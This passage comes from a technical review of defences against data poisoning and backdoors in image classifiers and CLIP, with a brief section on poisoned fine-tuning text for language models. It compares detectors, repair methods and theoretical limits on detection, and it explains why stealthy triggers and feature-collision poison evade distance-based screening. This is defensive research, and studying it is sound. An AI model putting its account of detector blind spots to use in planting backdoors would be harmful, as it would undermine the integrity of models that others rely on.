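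Recall and precision can't be calculated for Clothing1M because nobody has a complete list of its label errors. The evidence there is an improvement in accuracy on clean images, from 67.6% to 70.0%. Removing images at random didn't improve accuracy, so the gain came from which images *SAVA* removed. But accuracy on clean images doesn't show whether *SAVA* would remove a backdoor.

### Detectors that train on the suspect data

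PSBD and SCR don't use optimal transport. Both first train a model on the suspect data and let it learn the backdoor. PSBD then switches off random parts of the network (dropout) and measures how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. Confidence usually falls a lot for clean images but tends to stay high for poisoned ones, because the link between trigger and target class is strong. A small fall therefore suggests that an image is poisoned.

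For each training image, SCR finds the weighted average of clean features from the same class that comes closest to the image's features, and subtracts it. If a trigger adds the same thing to many images, the remainders share a direction. SCR looks for such a direction in each class, screens the classes, and flags the images that lie far along their class's direction.

Neither paper uses a transport detector as a baseline. The table lists the closest results on CIFAR-10. The row marked "re-test" comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran PSBD on the same data as SCR.

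| Detector and attack | Poison fraction | Clean images used | Recall | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LAVA*, square trigger | 5% | 10,000 | at least 80% | at most 17% | at least 20% |
| PSBD, TrojanNN trigger | 5% | 2,500 | 95% | 17.5% | 22% |
| PSBD, BadNets (re-test) | 1% | 300 | 100% | 11.3% | 8% |
| SCR, BadNets | 1% | 300 | 98% | 1.0% | 49% |

The first two rows are fairly comparable because both attacks come from the same original work on trojan triggers and both detectors flagged about a fifth of the dataset. PSBD seems to have caught more of the poison while using a quarter as many clean images, and it didn't need their labels. But *LAVA*'s "at least 80%" is only a lower limit, and the two triggers differ. SCR was tested on a different trigger with a fifth as much poison, so the gap between its precision and *LAVA*'s doesn't measure the difference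 between the methods. Its result does show that a detector can catch dirty-label patches without flagging as many clean examples as *LAVA* did.

PSBD's average recall depends heavily on which attacks are tested. Li and colleagues report an average of 99.4% on CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues found 74.1% when they re-tested it. PSBD averaged 97% on the eight dirty-label attacks in the re-test, but three clean-label attacks that the original paper hadn't included lowered the overall average, with recall of 0.2%, 2.6% and 14.1%. On the one clean-label attack that both papers tested, recall was above 95% in both.

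PSBD may also have performed worse in the re-test because there was less poison. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its recall against an attack that slightly warps images was 96% with 10% poison and 94% with 5%, but 4% in the re-test with 1%. The two teams used similar numbers of clean images there, so the smaller poison fraction is a likely cause, though the training also differed. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports that detectors that test whole models also generally had higher detection rates with more poison. The papers that introduced those detectors had used much more.

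SCR's average recall over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 was 99.7%, with 2.0% of clean images flagged. The 2.0% figure understates the share of clean images flagged in the attacked class. In one clean-label test, 500 of the 5,000 images in the attacked class were poisoned, and SCR flagged 2.4% of all clean images. The screening selected only the attacked class, so SCR flagged about 1,200 of that class's 4,500 clean images, or 27%, although the cut-off was meant to flag about 1%.

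SCR fits its direction to the training images, then sets the cut-off with reference images that it did not use in the fit. Yang and colleagues say this is why SCR would flag 47% to 63% of all clean images without the screening step. The same difference between the two sets of images probably also explains the losses in the attacked class.

Even so, after the removals and retraining on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 0.5%, compared with 94% when the same number of images was removed at random from each class. Accuracy on the target class was 93.0%, about two points lower than after removing only the poison.

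There are no published results for PSBD or SCR on feature collision, and both methods rely on the effects of a trigger, which that attack doesn't have. The tests of *LAVA* are more relevant to someone worried about a few dozen samples aimed at a single input, even though their precision was 0.4%.

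## Comparing decision patterns and image–caption pairs, and repairing data instead of removing it

Besides measuring how far training samples lie from a trusted reference, a defender can use optimal transport to compare how a model reached its predictions or to check whether a caption fits its image. Other defences keep the suspect data and try to make it harmless.

### Comparing the pixels behind each prediction

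A sticker of nine pixels barely moves an image, but a model with a backdoor relies heavily on those nine pixels. The method in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* looks for this reliance. It needs no trusted samples, but the defender must already suspect a particular class:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Compute a heatmap for every image in the suspicious class with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique takes the network's score for the class and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share.
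3. Keep the pixels that hold 99% of the heat.
4. Split the heatmaps into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each heatmap to the nearer of two centres, recomputes the centres and repeats.
5. Treat one of the clusters as poisoned.

The distance in step 4 is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Let Dᵢₖ be the distance between pixels i and k in one heatmap, D′ⱼₗ the distance between pixels j and l in the other, and πᵢⱼ the heat that moves from pixel i to pixel j. Then

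GW² = the minimum, over all transport plans π, of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² πᵢⱼπₖₗ.

Here, a transport plan has a low objective value if it sends pixels that are close together in one heatmap to pixels that are close together in the other, no matter how far the heat moves.

For example, suppose heatmap A has half its heat at position 0 and half at 1, B has half at 20 and half at 21, and C has half at 0 and half at 10. A and B could show the same sticker in two places. The W1 distance is 20 from A to B and 4.5 from A to C, while the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is 0 from A to B and about 6.4 from A to C.

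The formula multiplies entries of the plan by each other, so finding the best plan is no longer a linear programme, and a solver can stop at a worse one. The distance also ignores position, so a clean image that the model recognises by one small detail may resemble an image with a trigger.

The tests used German traffic signs. In the dirty-label attack, 50 km/h signs with a small yellow-green sticker were labeled "80 km/h". In the clean-label attack, the stickered signs kept their correct label. The table compares the method with activation clustering for 3 × 3 pixel stickers.

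| Attack | Poison in the class | Activation clustering: recall | Clean images flagged | Heatmap clustering: recall | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 10% | 96% | 14% | 93% | 0% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 21% | 40% | 91% | 0.1% |
| Dirty-label | 2% | 0% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| Clean-label | 10% | 90% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 84% | 0.1% | 96% | 0% |
| Clean-label | 2% | 100% | 45% | 100% | 46% |

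The results at 5% are good. The dataset has 43 classes, so 5% of an average class is only about 0.1% of all the images. But the method starts with the right class already known, and finding that class is a separate problem.

At 2%, both methods failed in the same way. They split the class roughly in half and put all the poison in one half, so recall was 0% or 100% depending only on which half counted as poisoned. The backdoors still worked, with attack success rates of 100% and 84%. K-means always returns two clusters, so it would split a clean class too, and the defender would have to decide whether the split indicated poisoning.

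Results from a single run can also be misleading. With 15% clean-label poison, activation clustering flagged no clean images in one run, but it flagged an average of 17% over ten runs with different trigger positions and images. Heatmap clustering was much steadier, flagging 0.02%. It did less well on faint stickers. With a third of the class poisoned and the faintest sticker, heatmap clustering found 58% of the poison and activation clustering found 74%, though the latter also flagged more clean images (19% against 7%).

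These experiments don't show how much the optimal transport distance contributes. Heatmap clustering differs from activation clustering in both the data it compares and the distance it uses, and no experiment tested heatmaps with an ordinary distance. Heatmap clustering is also far slower because of the Gromov–Wasserstein calculations. The paper suggests running activation clustering first and using heatmap clustering only for classes that look suspicious.

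### Giving images new captions

CLIP is trained on images with captions instead of class labels, so an attacker can pair an image with a caption about something else. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder then learn to give that image and caption similar features.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tries to break this link by giving images new captions during training. Earlier defences compared one feature vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. This method keeps a vector for each image region and each word or word piece, and solves a transport problem between the two sets. The transport cost per unit of mass from region u to word v is 1 − sᵤᵥ, where sᵤᵥ is the similarity of their features.

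Suppose a picture has two regions, a dog and some grass. If the caption words are "dog" and "lawn", with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the matching regions, the optimal transport distance is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. If the words are "red" and "bus" and every similarity is 0.1, the distance is 0.9, because every transport plan gives the same total.

The defence computes this cost between each image in a batch and a pool of 10,000 captions, mostly from recent batches. It then trains CLIP on each image paired with its lowest-cost caption. Further transport terms in the training loss pull matching image regions and words together. The published algorithm rematches captions only in every second pass through the data, so the other passes appear to still use the original pairs, including the poisoned ones.

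This defence needs no trusted samples and discards no images. But it can also separate clean images from their own captions, and the matching depends on encoders that are still being trained on poisoned data. The pool must also contain a reasonable caption for each image.

The table gives attack success rates for two of the five attacks, targeted poisoning of single images and a backdoor with a blended trigger. SAFECLIP, the stronger of the two earlier defences in the comparison, trains the model to match images with captions only on pairs it classifies as safe.

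| Dataset | Attack | No defence | SAFECLIP | Transport matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | Targeted | 68.75% | 25% | 6.25% |
| MSCOCO | Blended | 92.5% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | Targeted | 75% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | Blended | 87.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions, 1 million pairs | Targeted | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions, 1 million pairs | Blended | 99.3% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

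Zhang and colleagues write that their method reduced the attack success rate to 0% on all datasets, but their results include the two exceptions in the table. The targeted results are also imprecise. Every rate is a multiple of 6.25%, or one in 16, which suggests that each test had 16 target images. If so, the method beat SAFECLIP by only one image on two of the datasets, and zero successes in 16 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

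The same applies to the test that isolates the transport step. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that step with ordinary CLIP matching, targeted success rose from 0% to 12.5%, which would be two images. The evidence on the blended attack is stronger, because the attack's success rate fell from about 90% to almost zero on all three datasets.

The tests don't include poisoned pairs whose captions fit their images. One of the attacks is called "label-consistent", but according to the paper, every triggered image was a random picture with a caption for the attacker's class. An attack aimed at the defence had a 0% success rate on two datasets, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how well it works on an undefended model, so it may have been weak.

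With the defence, average accuracy across ten image-classification datasets rose from 10.4% to 13.1% when CLIP classified images without further training, and from 48.8% to 56.7% with a simple classifier trained on its features. Some of this gain comes from the additional loss terms, and accuracy fell slightly on a few datasets. The main drawback is computation time. One pass through the data took 2 hours 7 minutes, longer than the 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP, an earlier defence that also reassigns captions, but shorter than the 4 hours 11 minutes for SAFECLIP.

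### Repairing suspect images

Removing suspect samples also removes clean ones, as the low precision of *LAVA* showed. *Mendata* keeps every image and changes its pixels instead, so that the features of the untrusted images come to resemble those of the reference set. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Train a small neural network h under a penalty that keeps it close to 1-Lipschitz, so that its average is as high as possible on the untrusted images and as low as possible on the reference. The gap between the averages then approximates W1.
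2. Take the untrusted images on which h is highest (the top 5% for CIFAR-10), and change their pixels slightly in the direction that lowers h.

After at most 30 rounds, *Mendata* doubles all the changes to make the repair more thorough. The output of h serves as a dual potential, but *Mendata* uses the gradient of this output to alter images rather than using the output to rank them.

The original objective also penalizes large changes, but the experiments set the penalty's weight to zero and relied on the limit of 30 rounds instead. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, all with correct labels. *Mendata* and random noise used about 5,000 clean images as a reference. The accuracy figures come from the backdoor tests.

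| Defence | Accuracy | Targeted attacks that succeeded | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 17 of 20 | 89% |
| Train on the reference alone | 56% | 1 of 20 | 6.6% |
| Remove images whose neighbours have other labels | 86% | 3 of 20 | 9.7% |
| Add random noise | 91% | 4 of 20 | 36% |
| *Mendata* | 91% | 0 of 20 | 2.8% |

*Mendata* lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while removal lost almost six. *Mendata* had the advantage of a clean reference, though, which the removal method lacked. When a nearest-neighbour detector instead chose 5,000 reference images from the poisoned data, *Mendata*'s accuracy fell to 86%, with a backdoor success rate of 5%. Random noise did just as well in that test (87% and 4%). With 30,000 automatically chosen images, *Mendata* had a backdoor success rate of 5%, against 31% for noise at similar accuracy.

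The repair assumes that labels are right, because *Mendata* compares only image features and changing pixels can't correct a wrong label. If unpoisoned images differ from the reference images, such as those from a new type of camera, the method also alters them to be more like the reference.

The defender also ends up with altered data and no list of poisoned samples to investigate. That matters if the images are medical scans, or if the defender wants to know which contributor was responsible. The repair can also erase marks that data owners add to prove that someone trained on their images. In one test, owners had marked 10% of the CIFAR-100 images and could detect their use in all 20 trained models. After repair with a clean reference, they could detect it in only 4 of 20, and the models' accuracy fell from 71% to 68%.

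### Training with the poison still in the data

A defender can also leave the samples as they are and change the training. An early version of this idea, *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, dates from 2020. It trains a model for the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball, meaning all distributions whose W1 distance from the training data is at most some radius ρ. The model's parameters θ solve

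minimise over θ: the maximum, over all distributions G in the ball, of the average loss of θ on G.

If the ball contains the clean distribution P, the loss on clean data can't exceed this maximum. The radius therefore has to cover the shift caused by poisoning and the error from having a finite sample:

ρ = γ · W1(P, Q) + sampling error.

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula avoids an impractical search through every distribution in the ball. If the loss changes by at most L(θ) per unit of distance between data points, its average can rise by at most ρL(θ) anywhere in the ball. The defence can therefore minimise the ordinary training loss plus ρL(θ). In linear and logistic regression, L(θ) grows with the model's coefficients, so the added term penalises large coefficients, which is a standard technique in statistics.

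The tests used regression on wine ratings, Boston house prices and census records, with crude attacks such as replacing features with random noise. The penalty helped when much of the data was poisoned but reduced performance when none was, and the defender has to decide whether to use it without knowing if there is an attack.

Choosing ρ is also difficult, because the defender knows neither γ nor W1(P, Q). Even if both were known, the sampling error might be larger than the shift caused by the poison. For the roughly 800 training wines, each described by 12 numbers including the rating, n^(−1/d) is about 0.57 before constants, while 5% poison at a distance of 1 adds only 0.05. A ball large enough to cover both would mostly protect against sampling error. Like the loss bound of Just and colleagues, the guarantee covers only clean data, so it does not guarantee protection against backdoors.

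Reweighting avoids preparing for every distribution in a ball. With the weights that Jo and colleagues derive from the dual potentials, the outlier in the earlier example kept about 3% of a clean sample's weight. At that weight, 2,500 poisoned images would appear in training about as often as 75 clean ones. Clean-label poison would keep far more of its weight. If its potential were 1.7 and that of clean samples were 1.5, with the same τ = 2, each poisoned image would have about 90% of a clean sample's weight.

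Jo and colleagues tested the method on mislabelled data. They mainly measured accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. With 30% of the training labels flipped at random, the method reached 85.3%, compared with 68.9% for a method that corrects labels using nearest neighbours. Without added noise, both reached about 91%. Cutting the reference set of trusted images from 599 to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%.

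These gains depend on a reference chosen to favour rare groups. Waterbirds on land received, on average, ten times their weight under uniform weighting. Any poison given high weight for the same reason would also gain influence, so a defender worried about attacks should use a reference with the proportions expected in clean data.

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives transport a smaller role, within training. The method needs only ten clean images per class. It averages the features of each class's clean images and gives each training image the label of a similar average. Transport keeps these assigned labels spread evenly over the classes. The method leaves out of training any image whose assigned label differs from its dataset label. A separate check compares each image with clean images of the same class, and the model unlearns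 images that are far from all of them.

On CIFAR-10, the method found between 86% and 100% of the poisoned images in six tests, including two with a clean-label attack, and flagged 2% to 3% of the clean images. The attack success rate stayed below 2%. When 0.3% of the data was poisoned with a patch trigger, the method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 3% of the clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged images were poisoned. Training took 4.4 hours instead of 3.8.

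Removing transport from the method lowered accuracy from 92% to 16% and raised the attack success rate from 1% to 99%. Guo and colleagues suggest that nearly all the images were assigned the same label, so the model learned only one class. If that class is the attacker's target, a model that predicts it for almost everything has a high attack success rate even without a backdoor, so these results don't show that transport finds poison. In the main comparison, at 5% poison, the label check that uses transport found 1% of the images with a patch trigger, while the distance check alone found 98%. Transport seems to have kept the training stable, while other parts of the method did most of the detection.

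### Text for fine-tuning language models

No published detector seems to use transport distances to screen the prompts and responses that companies use to fine-tune language models. The nearest evidence comes from text classification. Jo and colleagues also tested their reweighting on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, using features from the language model BERT. With clean labels, its worst-group accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 69.6% for the nearest-neighbour method. With 30% of the labels flipped, both methods scored about 63%. The reweighting didn't show the large advantage it had on bird photographs, and neither test involved an attack.

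Written responses also have no fixed classes, so a defender can't use *LAVA*'s class-wise cost or restrict transport to samples with the same label. Matching the words of a prompt with those of its response, as Zhang and colleagues match image regions with captions, may not work well either. A good caption describes its image, but a correct answer can share little with its question, and a poisoned answer can stay on topic.

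Detectors for such text use other signals. RFTC, a method from 2025, compares each response with the output of a reference model and sets aside those that differ strongly. It then clusters these responses by their wording. Poisoned responses tend to form tight clusters because they share the attacker's chosen output, while unusual but clean responses vary more. The defender needs a trusted model instead of a trusted dataset. If an attacker's poisoned responses varied as much as clean ones, they would not form a tight cluster.

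## How stealth trades against detectability

An attacker can try to avoid detection by keeping poisoned samples close to clean ones. For attacks that reduce overall accuracy, this also limits the damage somewhat, so a defender has less reason to worry about one that barely changes the distance. A backdoor that barely changes the distance can still be harmful, because it does its damage on inputs that the distance doesn't take into account.

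### What a small distance guarantees

If a fixed model's loss changes by at most L per unit of ground cost, its average losses on two datasets differ by at most L times the W1 distance between them, for the same reason as in training against a Wasserstein ball. If the attacker can change labels, the ground cost must include them, since a new label changes the loss even when the image stays the same.

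Poisoning also changes the model, so the argument needs another step. Let θ₀ be the model with the lowest average loss on the clean data and θ the one with the lowest average loss on the poisoned data. Going from clean to poisoned data raises the loss of θ₀ by at most L · W1. On the poisoned data, θ does at least as well as θ₀. Going back to the clean data raises the loss of θ by at most L · W1 again. On clean data, therefore,

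loss of θ ≤ loss of θ₀ + 2L · W1.

In the earlier example, where 1% of the images moved by at most 0.5, W1 was at most 0.005, so with L = 2 the clean loss rises by at most 0.02. To ruin accuracy, an attacker has to move the distribution further or target a model with a large L. Neural networks can have a very large L, and with L = 1,000 the bound allows the loss to rise by 10, more than four times the cross-entropy loss of a model that gives ten classes equal probability (2.3). Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that existing defences failed against stealthy poisoning of regression models and sometimes left the model worse off than no defence.

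Theorem 1 in *LAVA* extends the Lipschitz argument to the class-wise cost, for two classes labelled 0 and 1. It makes four assumptions:

- The model's output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most ℓ per unit of feature distance.
- The loss changes by at most k per unit of change in the label or the output.
- Images with different labels are rarely close together. To check this, pick a pair of labels as the optimal plan matches them, then draw a training image with the first label and, independently, a reference image with the second. The probability that the labels differ while the images are closer than 1/t is at most q.
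- The label weight c in the ground cost is at least t/ℓ.

The theorem then states that

reference loss ≤ training loss + kℓ · W + 2kq,

where W is the class-wise distance. Just and colleagues expect q to be small because the optimal plan tends to match equal labels.

A small example contradicts the theorem. It has eight images, each at distance 1 from all the others, with four in each class. The reference has the right labels, and the training set has the same images with the two labels swapped. The class-wise cost represents a label only by the features of the images with that label, so moving each image to its copy under the other label has zero cost, and W = 0. Let k, ℓ, c and t all equal 1. A model that fits the training labels perfectly has a training loss of 0 and, if the loss is the absolute error, a reference loss of 1. Two images drawn independently from the same four are identical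 with probability 1/4, so q = 1/4 and the theorem limits the reference loss to at most 0.5.

The proof goes wrong where it applies the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula to a function that depends on both images of a pair. Its earlier steps support a similar bound, in which k times the share of mass that changes label replaces 2kq. In the example, that bound is exactly 1. An ordinary accuracy test would catch such a swap, but a class-wise distance of zero doesn't prove that the labels are right.

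### Damage outside the clean data

Even a correct bound of this kind covers only the loss on clean data, not the loss on triggered inputs. If the trigger in the 1% example moves each image by 0.5, then by the Lipschitz argument the loss on triggered inputs at deployment can rise by up to 0.5L, which is 100 times the 0.005L limit for the data as a whole. Poisoning a smaller fraction of the data reduces the distance the defender measures, but not the damage a working backdoor does to each triggered input.

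The argument does rule out some backdoors in very smooth models. A trigger that moves the image by 0.5 can lower the probability of the correct class from 1 to below 0.5 only if the model's output changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. The nine-pixel trigger from the earlier example moves the image by about 5.2, so a change of about 0.1 per unit is enough. A defender can therefore block small triggers by forcing the model to be smooth, but this may reduce accuracy, and larger triggers may still work.

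The bounds also fail to rule out feature collision, because damage to a single input barely changes an average. If the model misclassifies one more of 10,000 test images, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. Just and colleagues plot the class-wise distance against accuracy for several datasets and models, and accuracy falls as the distance grows. An attack that leaves accuracy intact doesn't follow this pattern. Just and colleagues also say their method may be weak against poison that resembles clean data.

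The poison fraction does not reliably predict damage. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting data are added. Diluting the poison in this way also lowers the transport distance.

### Close to clean data without overlapping it

Suppose an attacker alters each poisoned image by at most δ. Moving every altered image back to its original is a valid transport plan, and it moves each unit of mass a distance of at most δ, so W1 between the altered images and their originals is at most δ. Total variation between the two sets can still be 1, its largest possible value.

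Suppose every clean image has brightness values that are multiples of 0.01, and the attacker adds 0.001 to one pixel of each poisoned image. No poisoned image can equal a clean one, so the total variation distance between the poisoned images and their originals is 1, while the W1 distance is at most 0.001. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, the whole dataset moves by at most 0.00001 in W1.

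Adding the label term doesn't help detection much if the attack leaves labels unchanged. The feature term of the class-wise distance rises by at most γδ. Each class's features shift by at most δ times the poisoned share of that class, which averages to at most γδ over the classes. If the label term has weight c relative to the feature term, the total increase is at most (1 + c)γδ, or 2γδ with equal weights.

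Pan and colleagues argue from total variation that poison is detectable in principle. They assume that poisoned and clean samples have disjoint supports, meaning that no sample could come from both distributions. Total variation is then 1. Le Cam's bound, a standard result in statistics, says that when a single sample is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, the best possible detector has an error of

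½(1 − total variation).

When the distributions of clean and poisoned data have disjoint supports, the minimum detection error is zero, so a perfect detector exists. For this to hold, the poison must not occur naturally in clean data.

The bound doesn't give a way to find that detector. In the brightness example, a rule that flags any value that isn't a multiple of 0.01 catches every poisoned image, but the defender has to know that clean values follow this pattern. A transport distance doesn't use the pattern. It measures only how far the images moved, which was hardly at all. The detector ASSET is designed to learn the right rule from clean samples, but it failed on very imbalanced data.

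Disjoint supports are also a strong assumption for photographs, because camera noise can produce almost any small variation. Suppose clean images vary along the trigger's direction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A trigger that shifts an image by 0.1 in that direction gives a total variation of 0.04, so the best detector is wrong 48% of the time on a single image. A shift of 4 gives a total variation of 0.95 and an error of about 2%.

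### The limits of any detector

In the hypothesis test that Pichler and colleagues study, the dataset is poisoned with probability one half, so guessing has an error of 0.5. They compare four detectors, each with more information than the one before:

1. The trained model and some clean samples.
2. The training data and some clean samples.
3. The training data and the exact clean distribution P.
4. The training data, P and the poison distribution Q.

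Someone screening a dataset is in the second position. Someone in the third or fourth position has more information, which never makes the best detector worse, so a limit on detection that holds in either of those positions also holds in the second.

For the fourth detector, the limit follows from total variation. One sample from the training mixture differs from a clean one by a total variation of γ · TV(P, Q), and for N samples the total variation is at most N times as large. The error is therefore at least

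½ − (γN/2) · TV(P, Q).

Here γN is the expected number of poisoned samples. With 250 of them and a total variation distance of 0.001, the error is at least 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, even for a detector given the exact distributions of clean and poisoned data.

But such poison would rarely do harm. With a total variation distance of 0.001, we can pair draws from Q with draws from P so that they match 99.9% of the time. In at least 75% of cases, the whole poisoned dataset matches a clean one, and training on it gives the same results. Poisoning can therefore raise the probability of any outcome, including a working backdoor, by at most 25 percentage points.

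The same reasoning shows how harm makes an attack detectable. Suppose a backdoor appears in a share a of the models trained on poisoned data and a share b of those trained on clean data. A defender who knows the trigger can train a model on the suspect data, test it for the backdoor and raise an alarm if it is there. The error of this detector is

½ − (a − b)/2.

If the attack works 90% of the time and the behaviour never appears after clean training, the error is 5%. Someone who knows what to look for can therefore always detect a reliable backdoor, however small W1 is.

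The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and Pichler and colleagues prove a much stricter limit for this case. They consider all pairs of distributions whose total variation is at least 1 − β, where β is positive but can be arbitrarily small. If a sample can take infinitely many values, every detector that doesn't know Q, even one that knows P exactly, does no better than guessing against at least one of these pairs.

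The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose the clean distribution P is uniform over K values, and the poisoned distribution Q is uniform over a secret subset of βK of them. Each poisoned sample by itself looks like a clean one, so only repeated values can reveal the subset. Repeats are rare until the number of samples approaches √(βK).

If the number of possible values is finite, a large enough dataset can in principle overcome the limit. The table gives the minimum number of training samples for an error of 10% with β = 0.001.

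| Dataset | Training samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | 10⁹ |
| MNIST | 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

These sample sizes are necessary but not sufficient. Pichler and colleagues also prove a sufficient sample size, but it is useful only when there are few possible values. With ten values, 5% poison and the same β, it is about 106,000 samples for an error of 10%.

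The image rows are of little use for judging real photographs, because they count every possible arrangement of pixels and the proof makes all of these equally likely in the clean data. The theorem also doesn't require the poison to do any harm, and a random selection from a uniform distribution would be unlikely to give an attacker a useful backdoor. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that catches every change in distribution, but one that catches every harmful attack may still be possible.

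In a small example, Pichler and colleagues found, for each detector that tests the data along one fixed direction, an attack that changed the classifier's decisions without changing the distribution the detector tested. In the case they plotted, half of the 150 samples were poisoned, yet the test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm. But these were weak detectors, and a test that used several directions might have detected the change.

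The general limit does not apply when the clean distribution P and the poison distribution have disjoint supports. A detector that knows P can then raise an alarm at any sample that is impossible under P, and it misses the attack only if the dataset happens to contain no poisoned samples. A defender who has only a reference set of clean data can't apply this rule, because almost every new clean photograph is also absent from the reference set.

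Assumptions about the attack can help such a defender. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the set of possible attacks is narrow enough for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable, a detector with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one that knows both P and Q. They conclude that detection can work, but only with assumptions about the data or the attacker.

### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

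Some backdoors exist without any attacker. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". The paper also cites earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made models more likely to predict "deer". In both cases the training data are unpoisoned, so their distance to a clean reference does not reveal the backdoor.

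Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto images of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model's predictions towards "cat". Cats in hats are rare but plausible, and the researchers question whether a detector should flag such images at all. They argue that a trigger can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data.

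Comparing the training data with a trusted reference set can help detect poisoning. If 5% of the cats in the training images wear hats and only 0.1% of those in the reference images do, the difference may be measurable. But an honest contributor who photographs cats in costumes would cause the same difference, so the distance can't show whether someone added the hats to control the model.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind four kinds of defence and how each can fail:

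| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in a network's representation | The attacker makes the representations similar |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | The trigger has another form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Some clean-label attacks do improve it |
| Features with many examples are enough for good accuracy | Rare features also matter |

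Transport detectors mostly rely on the first assumption, and they measure the separation from a reference set. Defences of the fourth kind can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned samples won't change a prediction. If the model is to stay accurate, the guarantee can cover only a few poisoned samples, because many useful features in real datasets appear in only a few examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k training samples contain that feature. The output could be, for instance, the probability of the label given in the dataset. The feature's strength at k is

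g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such sample. To estimate it for a simple trigger, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled them and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

A trigger's strength doesn't depend on how far it moves an image, so a trigger that barely changes W1 can still be the strongest feature in the data. Work on detecting backdoors by feature strength assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature, because any stronger feature would make a better backdoor. But clean data also have a strongest feature. The same work notes that one more picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed, so a detector based on strength might flag the rare dogs. The defender still needs a way to decide whether the strongest feature is malicious.

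### Detecting an attack by its effect

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that effective poisoning is detectable, with almost no restriction on how the attacker chooses the changes. This looks like the opposite of what Pichler and colleagues conclude, but the defender in Esfandiari and colleagues' proof has a training set known to be clean, and compares a model trained on that set with one trained on the suspect data.

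The comparison uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer:

1. For an input and each possible label, find the share of comparison examples that look at least as unusual to the model as this combination. This share is the label's p-value.
2. Keep every label whose p-value exceeds a threshold ε.
3. Do this with both models, and flag the input if the two sets have no label in common.

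Suppose the clean model gives a triggered stop sign a p-value of 0.6 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit", while the suspect model gives 0.03 and 0.7. With ε = 0.05, the clean model's set contains only "stop" and the suspect model's set contains only "speed limit", so the test flags the image.

The guarantee for clean inputs requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. If both training sets are clean, each prediction set then misses the true label with probability at most ε. The test should therefore flag at most 2ε of clean inputs, the sum of the two probabilities. Esfandiari and colleagues give the slightly lower limit 1 − (1 − ε)², but they assume that two sequences are independent even though both contain the same test example. At ε = 0.05, the two limits are 10% and 9.75%.

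Detectability follows almost directly from the paper's definition of an effective attack. The clean model's prediction set (the labels it rates as plausible) must exclude the attacker's label, and the suspect model's must exclude every other label, so the two sets can't overlap. An attack can succeed in the usual sense without meeting this definition, for example if the suspect model ranks the attacker's label first but still has the true label in its prediction set.

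In the main experiments, a patch served as the trigger. The table gives results at ε = 0.05.

| Dataset | Poison fraction | Attack success rate | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
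| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test missed few triggered images once the backdoor worked reliably. In the fifth row, though, the attack succeeded on 88% of the triggered images and the test flagged 72.5%, so roughly 15% fooled the model without being flagged. The poison fractions also understate the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, 0.002% is a single image, but the experiment poisoned a new random selection in every pass through the data, so the model could train on many different poisoned images.

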